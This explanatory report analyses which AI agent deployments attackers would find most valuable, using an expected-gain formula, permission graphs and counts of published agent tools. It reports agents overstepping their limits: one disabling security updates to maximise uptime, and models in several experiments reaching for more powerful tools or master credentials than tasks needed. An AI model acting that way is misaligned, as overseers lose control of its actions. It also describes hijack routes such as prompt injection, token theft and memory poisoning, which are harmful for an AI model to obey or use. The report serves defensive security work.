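# Which AI deployments are the most valuable targets for attackers, and how much oversight they need

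## What is an AI deployment position, and how can an attacker take it over?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling software tools, often without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to reset passwords, pay invoices, edit personnel records and change running software. An agent needs permissions to do this work, and an attacker who gains control of the agent can use them too. Because permissions differ between agents, some are far more attractive targets than others. Identifying those agents requires a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, what they want and how they could get it.

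The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Tools are central to both descriptions, and they also make attacks more serious. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) says that a manipulated prompt used to produce incorrect text, but causes incorrect actions when the model has tools.

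### One agent and one invoice

A wholesaler might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. Suppose a packaging supplier emails an invoice for €4,200 as a PDF. The scaffolding software gathers everything the model will read: the company's standing instructions, some notes from earlier work, the email and the contents of the PDF. The model is a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. It produces a structured request to use a tool that looks up purchase orders. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next request. The order matches the invoice, so this request goes to the payment tool, which is called an action tool because it changes something outside the agent, whereas the lookup only reads. Finally, the agent saves a note that this supplier bills in two instalments. The note goes into its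 memory, a store of text that it will load again in later sessions.

The accounting system identifies the account and access token being used, not the model using them. The account is much like an employee's, and the token is a digital key that lets software act in an account without a password. OAuth is the common standard for issuing such tokens. A token usually has a scope, such as permission to send email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary scopes do not record the task or the recipient. At the wholesaler, the token used to pay the packaging supplier would also work for paying someone else.

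Products of this kind are already on sale. Microsoft's Payables Agent takes vendor invoices from a mailbox and can help create new vendors in the company's accounting software. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)*, it runs in the background in the context of the user who activated it. Microsoft describes it as acting "as a user", with access limited to the parts of the product it needs.

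A permission is anything another system lets the agent do, such as read a mailbox, open a purchase order or release a payment. The agent's position is the role it fills, defined by what it may read, what it may change and who relies on it. The wholesaler's agent reads supplier emails and purchase orders, changes the payment queue, and produces figures that the finance director uses for the cash forecast. The position stays the same if the company switches to another vendor's model, but moving the old model to the search box on the company's website would put it in a different position, one much less valuable to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that an attack that does little inside a tightly confined agent could leak data or change systems if the agent has broad file access and stored credentials.

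Now suppose the clerks get tired of typing in new suppliers, so the company lets the agent create supplier records and, a few months later, update bank details. Each change looks small, but the agent can now invent a supplier and pay it, which breaks separation of duties, the rule that no person or program can complete a sensitive transaction alone. This is permission concentration, the gathering of many permissions, or a few very powerful ones, in one AI system or its credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at launch.

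An AI agent can have permissions that nobody decided to grant. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) models an agent as four parts: the model, its tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority available to the agent. The tools inherit whatever the environment contains, including stored keys and network access. According to Goel, risk arises, even without a software flaw, when the agent has more authority than the task requires and its tools expose that authority, especially when untrusted text influences the model.

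### Five routes to a hijack

Hijacking an AI system means making it use its permissions for an outsider's purpose, by any route. An employee counts as an outsider if they lack the permission in question. NIST uses "agent hijacking" more narrowly, to mean indirect prompt injection, one of the five routes below.

The simplest way for an attacker to misuse an agent is to send it a request through a normal channel, such as a staff login or a public chat window. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to patch all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to. The organisation wrongly assumed that anyone able to make a request was entitled to the result. Such an agent also makes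 a stolen staff login more useful, because an intruder can ask the agent for documents that the login itself could not open.

Prompt injection plants instructions in text that the AI system reads, which it then follows as if they came from its operator. The attacker needs a way to get text in front of the model, and for an invoice agent an email address may be enough. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system may obey. Security specialists call this indirect injection, because the attacker never touches the AI system. (When a user types the malicious text straight into the system, they call it direct injection, which overlaps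 with simply asking.)

David C's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers largely solved that problem by making the database treat whatever is typed into the form as data. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. Developers can train models to prioritize the operator's instructions or mark outside text as untrusted. Both make attacks succeed less often, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate the problem. Surapani and colleagues add that even a failure rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions, because the attacker can keep trying. Companies can also control who supplies the text. Microsoft lets customers decide whether vendors can email the Payables Agent's mailbox directly, and notes that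 if vendors can't, employees see the invoices first and can spot fraud. That should help against fake invoices, but probably less against hidden text in a file that looks ordinary.

Stealing a token bypasses the model. An attacker with a copy of a working key can act from another machine while the agent is idle. Many keys are what Surapani and colleagues call bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them, so the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keys can be stolen when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Keys also leak by accident, such as when a failed job writes one into an error log. Some newer tokens work only with a second secret that stays on the agent's machine, which makes a stolen copy harder to use but does not help if someone has fooled the agent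 itself.

To compromise a tool or supplier, the attacker needs control of a component that the agent already uses. At the wholesaler, this could be the outside service that extracts text from PDFs. Its output goes straight into the text that the model reads, even though the service would not seem sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool can run malicious code and also deliver prompt injections. Attackers can also exploit a tool's description. Models choose tools by reading short descriptions of what each one does, and the Australian Signals Directorate reports that they pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In its procurement scenario, the attacker breaks into a low-risk tool and ends up approving payments. The organisation had judged the tool by its modest job and overlooked what it was connected to.

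The remaining route is to tamper with the model or its memory, which requires a way to alter something the system will load later. An attacker can tamper with the model by corrupting its training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal. Memory is usually easier to reach. An email could lead the wholesaler's agent to save a note that the packaging supplier has changed banks, and the agent might act on that note weeks later, when no one would connect the payment with the email. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Patlan and others that found agents can be more vulnerable to injections through memory than to direct ones, because the model treats a planted entry as established history.

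In practice these routes overlap. An injected email can corrupt memory or expose a token, and a stolen token can give access to a supplier's tool. Identifying what each component accepts without verification is therefore more useful to defenders than classifying attacks.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file in which the compiler would store debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating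 system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the company's authority for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but no way to tell the system which one it was using. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone added a permission. Similarly, a new permission can make a harmless AI agent deployment dangerous without any change to the software.

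Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a reference to the user's own file, and the compiler could not reach the billing records on the user's behalf. This is harder to arrange for an agent that receives the company's instructions and a stranger's invoice mixed together in one text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sound but awkward for the invoice agent, whose job is to read outsiders' text and act on it. A stranger has no right to release the wholesaler's payments, so an agent that followed the rule strictly could read invoices but never pay them.

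Papers define the term differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases where the authenticated user lacks permission for a resource and the agent has it, as when an ordinary employee asks for everyone's salary and the agent looks them up. A prompt injection emailed to a finance clerk's agent would fall outside this definition, since the clerk may well have permission to make payments. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes such injections: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broader definition is more useful for a threat model because in both cases the attacker borrows authority that belongs to someone else. Token theft is different because the attacker takes the authority directly, without confusing the agent.

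*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this pattern can defeat many kinds of process, not only those involving AI. It considers language models particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train them to question a requester's authority.

### Why the logs look normal

Surapani and colleagues describe one such attack. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a task that only involves reading. One email asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent, a second agent to which it delegates part of the work, but the read-only limit is not passed on. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Its log accurately records a known account, a genuine token and a permitted action, but not that a sentence in a stranger's email prompted the payment.

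Surapani and colleagues consider a call like this more dangerous than one with no valid credential, because it passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems. Anomaly-detection software may not help much either, since it learns from normal behaviour and a hijacked invoice agent still pays invoices. Better records would help, and David C recommends keeping the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to succeed.

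### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

News reports often conflate three kinds of event. In the first, AI is the target, as when someone hijacks the wholesaler's agent with a doctored invoice. In the second, AI is the attacker's tool, as when a criminal uses their own agent to break into the wholesaler's network. In the third, an AI system does damage with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Milder versions are easy to produce. In a small experiment by Goel, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a task that required only reading and writing files, but in four of ten runs it also used a far more powerful command-line tool.

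NIST's request for information covers attacks on agents and misbehaviour without an attacker, but excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum sets much the same scope. It makes sense to consider attacks and malfunctions together because tighter permissions limit the damage from both. However, the damage is likely to fall in different places, because an attacker can compare positions and choose among them, whereas a malfunction can happen in any deployment, valuable or not. The question of where attackers will aim is therefore about attacks on AI, including those carried out with AI.

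## What makes one position worth more to an attacker than another?

An attacker who can choose among several AI agents will tend to pick the one that offers the most for the effort. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that there are far fewer attackers than the two billion internet users, and that most people with poor security escape harm because nobody targets them. Security textbooks often leave out this choice of target. Their model, in which one defender must block everything because one attacker keeps trying until something works, cannot describe the internet's users. Herley says an attack makes sense for a criminal who wants money only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The gain is averaged over failed and successful attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash.

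Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary mathematical study by two Federal Reserve economists, also subtract an expected penalty for getting caught. AI agents call for one more term, because much of what an attacker gains may lie in other accounts that the agent opens. Together these give a formula for a single attempt:

> Expected gain = p × (direct gain + sum over opened positions of q × gain there) − cost of the attempt − expected penalty

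Here p is the probability that the attempt hijacks the agent, by any route. The direct gain is whatever the attacker can get with the agent's own permissions. An opened position is any account, agent or system that the attacker can enter through the hijacked agent, and q is the probability that the attacker enters and uses it. The cost covers the attacker's time and tools. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting harm to the attacker, such as prison for a thief or retaliation against a state.

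*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models attackers and defenders as players in a game. It uses a similar payoff, which is the value of the compromised assets minus the cost of each action and a penalty for detection. A partly compromised asset counts for half its value.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs two agents, an attempt on either one succeeds 5% of the time (p = 0.05), and the penalty is zero. All the figures here are invented. The first agent pays invoices, up to $50,000. Compromising it gives the attacker access to nothing else, so an attempt yields 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500 on average.

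The second agent works on the IT help desk and has no access to money, but it can reset the password of a manager who approves payments of up to $2 million. An attacker who controls the agent has a 30% chance of logging in as that manager and getting the money out (q = 0.3). An attempt on the help-desk agent is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.3 × $2,000,000 = $30,000 on average.

| Agent | Average yield of an attempt | Net gain if an attempt costs $10,000 | Net gain if an attempt costs $100 |
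|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | $2,500 | −$7,500 | $2,400 |
| Help-desk agent | $30,000 | $20,000 | $29,900 |

If each attempt costs $10,000, only the help-desk agent is worth attacking, but at $100 both are. The payment agent would match the help-desk agent's yield only if 60% of attempts against it succeeded, instead of 5%.

The company could make the help-desk agent a much less valuable target without changing the agent itself. If large payments needed a second manager's approval and q fell to 0.02, an attempt would yield only $2,000.

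The same technique could have either price. If it costs $100,000 to develop and almost nothing to reuse, each attempt costs about $10,000 when the attacker targets ten companies and about $100 when they target a thousand. Herley calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost. Most types of attack aren't scalable, including any that need research or conversation for each victim. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI to make such tailored attacks much cheaper.

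### What changes the terms

Exposure is how easily an outsider can put text, requests or code in front of an AI system, and it affects both p and the cost. Anyone can email an agent that reads a public mailbox. If an agent only takes requests from logged-in staff, an outsider may first have to steal a login, which costs money and can fail.

An attacker keeps more of the gain when the theft can't be reversed, as with a stolen document. Herley notes that banks, by contrast, can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method, and each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. If the bank in the example recovered 80% of the payment agent's losses, an attempt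 would yield $500 instead of $2,500.

A longer time to detection gives an attacker more chances to move from the first agent to other accounts, so it raises q as well as the direct gain. Faster detection should help, but Nagaraj and Lee warn that it can also redirect attacks. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a monitored channel and one the defender cannot see. As monitoring improves, the attacker gains less from the monitored channel, so they put more effort into the hidden one and do more harm there. This result depends on total effort staying fixed, and an attacker who gave up when returns fell would behave differently. Removing a dangerous permission works better in their model, because it makes the harmful act harder and reduces what the attacker can gain from trying.

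Gatekeeping authority, the power to grant or restore access for others, adds to the sum the positions an attacker could reach by using it. This is why the help-desk agent in the example is worth so much. Finally, if an agent or component serves many organisations, a single hijack may bring the attacker a gain from each of them, although its owner may also defend it better.

### Tracing reach on a permission graph

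The sum in the formula depends on a position's reach, which is everything an attacker can get to from it, including through the accounts and systems it opens. Security teams can work out reach by drawing a graph with a dot for each agent, account, system and data store, and an arrow from A to B wherever control of A offers a way to take control of B. For example, A might hold B's access token, be able to reset B's password, or write text that B reads and acts on. A's reach is every dot an attacker can get to by following arrows from A.

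This method is older than AI agents. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used graphs of this kind to combat "identity snowball attacks", in which an intruder takes over one computer and uses the privileges of whoever is logged in there to break into others. The intruder can then use the privileges of people logged in on those machines, so the attack can keep growing.

To turn reach into expected gain, the team needs a probability for each arrow. Probabilities multiply along a chain. If the help-desk agent gives an attacker a 10% chance of taking over an IT administrator's account, and that account gives a 50% chance of taking over the backup system, then q for the backup system is 5%. When two separate routes lead to the same account, adding their probabilities would overstate the risk. If the routes have chances of 0.3 and 0.2 and succeed or fail independently, the probability that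 at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. The sum should also count the $2 million only once, since the attacker can only steal it once.

Finding all the arrows is harder than doing the arithmetic. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of permission to read email, which an agent can use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. An inventory that lists this permission as "read email" therefore misses an arrow to every account whose reset links go to that mailbox.

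*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as every operation the agent can cause, whether directly or through a credential or tool within its reach. The paper also argues that many dangerous powers are combinations of ordinary ones. For example, reading private data, reading text from strangers and sending messages outside the company are each ordinary, but an agent that can do all three may follow a stranger's instruction to send the private data out. The paper cites a report of a similar case, in which an agent read a malicious instruction in a public code repository, then read its user's private repositories and published them.

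### What a review of individual permissions misses

Companies usually review access one permission at a time, following the principle of least privilege, which says that an account should hold only the permissions its task requires. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege remains necessary but misses two things. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent that has no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve access for others. The second is composition, where what an agent can bring about depends partly on the other agents it can influence.

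Parisel's alternative starts by mapping the company as a tree, with divisions branching into departments and departments into resources. The distance between two resources depends on how far up the tree their branches meet, and it quadruples with each level. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then raises the distance if either resource is sensitive. In Parisel's worked example, two sensitive resources are about 0.05 apart if they are in different departments of Finance, and about 0.22 apart if one is in Finance and the other is in Engineering.

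The next step is to draw a graph of influence between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The pair's permissions must also span at least a distance set by the company, which keeps minor local contacts out of the graph. Parisel treats every message channel as running both ways, because an agent that only receives tasks still sends back results, which could contain a prompt injection. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it and all the agents reachable from it may do.

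In one case from the example, an agent files evidence in a review queue and requests the release of something it cannot obtain on its own authority. A second agent reads the evidence and writes the decision. Each agent stays within the company's single-agent limit of 0.5, and a reviewer looking at either one alone would find nothing unusual. But because the decision depends on evidence from the first agent, an attacker who hijacks that agent could plant false evidence and obtain the approval without compromising the second.

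The theory flags arrangements that deserve a review, but it tends to overstate risk because it counts everything that a reachable agent may do, even if an attacker would seldom get that far. It is also too coarse to rank targets. It assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it because both concern the same resource, and its labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss or availability. Parisel illustrates the method on a made-up company and leaves testing its precision to future work. The method can supply some of the arrows for a permission graph, but a company would still have to estimate the probabilities and gains.

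### Identity systems as the top tier

Security teams have long given special protection to the systems that decide who can log in and what they can do. Microsoft's older model for Windows networks divided systems into tiers, with these identity systems in the top tier, Tier 0, to stop intruders from moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* replaces Tier 0 with a broader "control plane", which covers identity systems and other central controls on access. A management plane, which IT staff use to configure and run systems, and a data and workload plane, which contains the business's applications and data, sit below it. Microsoft now lists AI agents, along with people and ordinary software, among the things that need access to these planes.

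Microsoft calls the data and workload plane the primary objective of most attacks but reserves the strongest protection for the control plane. The formula helps explain why. Applications and data offer most of the direct gain. An identity system may offer little direct gain, but it gives an attacker a path to other positions throughout the company, often with a high q.

A company could easily put the help-desk agent in the wrong tier, because its work looks like customer service and its software may sit among the ordinary business applications. But if the agent can reset an administrator's password, anyone who hijacks it has a way into the control plane. Its tier should therefore depend on the most powerful account it can restore access to. An agent that can only reset the passwords of shop-floor staff would be a much less serious concern.

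### Thieves, spies and saboteurs

The value of a position also depends on what the attacker wants. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish profit-seekers, states that gain access so they can cause disruption later, and attackers who simply want to cause damage. In their account, profit-seekers have reason to avoid the most important systems, because each further increase in harm earns them less than the last, while a prominent target attracts more police attention. The other two types care much less about cost or punishment. Spies deserve separate treatment because they want information and may never disrupt anything.

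Suppose the company in the example has two more agents. One searches the executives' email but can't change anything. The other runs the company's servers and backups.

A thief would probably start with the help-desk agent because of the manager's account, and might try the payment agent if attempts took little effort. The email agent would be useful mainly for the reset links or payment details it could find. Access alone is often hard to sell. Herley reports, for example, that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

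A spy might rank the email agent first. The payment agent's $50,000 cap does not matter to someone who is not trying to steal money, and a fraudulent payment would draw attention. Time to detection matters greatly to spies because they benefit from staying unnoticed for months. Some measures of an agent's power would understate its value to a spy. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which would rank the email agent last. They deliberately leave confidentiality out of this score and handle it through separate limits on dangerous combinations. A company that used the weights without those limits would overlook one of the agents most valuable to a spy.

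A saboteur would look first at the agent that runs the servers, especially if it could also delete the backups. This attacker's direct gain is lasting damage, so a backup that the agent cannot reach makes the position less valuable even if p stays the same.

The help-desk agent would probably rank high for all three because its password resets could open a payment approver's account, an executive's mailbox or a server administrator's console. The company may not know in advance which of these an attacker wants.

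### Three predictions about where attackers will aim

One prediction is that attackers will target the most powerful positions. Microsoft says that a relatively small number of privileged identities have power over most business assets, and that attackers focus on reaching them instead of attacking every system separately. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* offers some economic support. It concludes that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs the value to be visible and very concentrated, with a few victims worth a great deal and most worth little. When powerful permissions are concentrated in a few AI agents, the value of attacking different agents becomes unequal in this way. If the prediction is right, records should show attackers spending time and money on well-defended agents with powerful permissions while leaving easier targets alone.

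The rival view is that attackers will take the most exposed positions, whatever permissions those positions have. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) shows that the large initial cost of developing an attack gives attackers a reason to put off making new ones. A criminal with a working prompt injection might therefore send it to every agent that reads email before developing anything for a single valuable target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) similarly argues that mass attacks have to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

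Attackers may also be unable to tell which agents are powerful. Herley calculates how hard it is to select victims when few are worth attacking. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to make a profit, they need a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. From outside, a chat window connected to the payroll system can look much like one that only answers questions about opening hours. If exposure matters most, recorded victims should have widely varying permissions, and many of the hijacks should yield very little.

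The remaining prediction is that attackers will prefer a shared supplier, such as the company behind a model or tool that many organisations use. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the gain from compromising a supplier grows with the number of organisations that depend on it, while the effort and risk need not grow as fast, so beyond some number of customers the supplier becomes the best target. Stronger defences and harsher penalties raise that number, and for a cautious thief it may be very high. Single break-ins that harm many organisations at once would be evidence for this view, and they could matter a great deal even if they were rare.

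A single attack can fit more than one of these predictions. An intruder might enter through an exposed agent that reads customer email and then move towards the help-desk agent. Microsoft describes attackers moving in a similar way from stolen credentials to high-value roles. To test the predictions fairly, investigators would need to record both the first system the attacker took over and the one they were trying to reach.

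### What the formula leaves out

Attackers have to act on guesses. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* models an attacker who maximises the expected payoff according to their own beliefs about the network, which may be wrong. Nagaraj and Lee instead assume that the attacker knows how the defender has arranged the system, a cautious assumption common in security. Real attackers probably know less than that but more than Herley's criminals, who struggle to tell good targets from bad ones. For example, a supplier's public documentation may reveal what an agent product can do, but not which permissions a particular customer has given it. An attacker who overestimates those permissions may attack a position even when doing so is unprofitable according to the formula.

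The formula also covers only one attempt. At p = 0.05, an attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. Blocking an attacker after a few failed attempts can therefore matter as much as lowering p. Because attackers respond to defences, any ranking goes out of date. Once the company requires a second approval for large payments, the help-desk agent's value to a thief falls and another position becomes the best target.

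An attacker's gain can differ greatly from the victim's loss. A criminal might earn $2,000 by locking a hospital's records while the hospital loses millions and has to turn patients away. The formula ranks positions by how attractive they are to attackers, so a company deciding how much to spend on protecting each one also needs to know how much harm a hijack would do.

Averages can hide rare disasters too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a saboteur will cripple a shared system this year, and that every other outcome is a minor theft. The worst 2% of outcomes are then all catastrophes, however small the thefts are. Nagaraj and Lee use this reasoning to argue that past incidents are a poor guide to the worst case. Most recorded attacks come from profit-seekers, who have reasons to avoid the most important systems, so the record contains little evidence about attackers who would target those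 systems anyway. They recommend that financial supervisors test institutions against imagined scenarios instead of relying on past losses. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't measure the size of the likely bias in the record.

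## Which permissions do AI systems already hold?

Nobody keeps a register of the permissions companies have given their AI agents. The nearest substitute is a count of the tools developers have published for agents. Most of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one that reads a calendar or one that sends a payment.

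### Counting 177,436 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 public tools created from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Removing duplicates, entries that no user had starred and entries that were not working servers left 19,388. A language model then sorted the servers' tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools. Human validators agreed with the model 81% of the time.

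Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Stein could find download counts for only 3,854 of the servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, so an email-sending tool adds to the total even if no agent ever calls it. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. An agent's abilities in a browser depend on which accounts it has logged in to, so a list of its tools may be a poor guide to its permissions.

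Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools, while education, HR and professional development account for 1%. Identity management has no separate category. A tool that resets passwords would probably count as IT, so the 67% may include some of the tools with the most control over who gets access.

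To estimate the stakes, Stein matched the tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. Finance is an exception. Its high-stakes occupations have more action tools than the overall pattern predicts, though that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives accountants, financial managers and financial services agents as examples. In other high-stakes fields, tools tend to do less consequential work. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

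O\*NET's question covers the effects of a worker's decisions but not how much the worker can access, so a systems administrator's tools may be worth more to an attacker than their medium rating suggests.

The number of servers able to make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds. The count also depends on the method. PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026), a scan by a company that sells software for controlling agents' tool calls, found financial tools on only 783 of 32,820 servers in July 2026. PolicyLayer sorted tools mainly by the verbs in their names, whereas Stein had a language model read the descriptions. Neither count covers how much money an agent may send or who must approve it, though these largely determine how valuable a payment agent is to a thief.

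### What companies run in private

Publishing a tool doesn't mean that anyone has given an AI system permission to use it. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out, and they miss many ready-made connectors and remotely hosted servers. The biggest gap is the software that companies build for themselves. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a larger count by the AI developer Cohere, found 696,291 tools on 123,069 public servers in May 2026. Cohere notes that companies also build servers for their own systems and never publish them, and thinks these are probably weighted towards back-office work. That work includes paying invoices and editing personnel records, so HR's 1% share of public tools is a poor guide to how many HR agents exist.

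Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of them, and no other field, including finance, made up more than a few percent. Some calls were more sensitive, such as retrieving patients' medical records or deploying patches to live web applications. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

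These figures are less reassuring about attacks than about accidents. A call that reads a confidential file presumably counts as reversible because it changes nothing, but nobody can take back a stolen copy. The data come from one provider, Anthropic, which used another of its models to classify the calls. Counting calls gives extra weight to coding agents, which may edit files hundreds of times in one job, while a payroll agent might make a handful of calls a month. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from simulations.

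More surveys of companies' AI use cover finance than any other sector. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers all kinds of AI, found that four of the five most common uses were back-office functions and that 79% of respondents were at least piloting process automation. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey on agents in which over half of firms were experimenting and around 21% had moved beyond a pilot. CIO Dive reports a much higher figure from the Cloud Security Alliance, which found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. The surveys may differ in whom they asked and what they counted as deployment. Agents seem to be common in finance, but a firm that has one may still be testing it.

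Official British figures are older. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* relies on findings published in 2024. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have since run a survey that asks about agents. It was open until 31 July, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

The most detailed survey on infrastructure comes from Teleport (2026), which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access-control software for infrastructure and AI agents. It commissioned interviews with 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Official guidance advises keeping agents to low-risk tasks, yet 43% of these leaders said that AI changed their infrastructure without human oversight at least once a month. Another 7% did not know how often this happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged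 AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, the respondents were all in the United States, and the survey defined AI broadly enough to include incident detection and communication between machines as well as agents.

### When companies give agents too much

In Teleport's survey, about 70% of the leaders said that AI systems had more access than a human in the same role, and 67% of organisations still gave AI static credentials (keys that do not change). Organisations whose AI had excessive permissions reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% among those that limited AI to what each task needed. This is only a correlation, though Teleport presents it as evidence that access causes incidents. The correlation could also arise because a team that has just investigated an incident is more likely to know that its AI had too much access.

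Tools often come in bundles that are larger than anyone needs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server offers over 90 tools, and that most software for running agents gives users no easy way to choose a safe subset. Almost all of this software also turns on new tools automatically, so if a server update adds a tool that deletes code repositories, the agent can use it immediately without anyone's approval. PolicyLayer counted 39 tools on the server from Stripe, a payments company, of which five move money and five delete or cancel something. A company that wants an agent only to look up charges has to block the other tools itself.

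Users also let agents act more freely as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but an interruption can come too late to stop a harmful action.

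### When agents choose too much

An agent with several suitable tools can pick one more powerful than the task requires, as in Goel's small experiment with the command line. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. In one HR task, the agent must change an employee's manager. Three of its tools do this through the normal HR process, with checks and an audit log. The other three use far more authority, for example by writing directly to the employee database or using master credentials to update every company directory. Any of the six can finish the job, but the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error.

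Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The models were much more likely to use a powerful tool after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 tasks after two failed.

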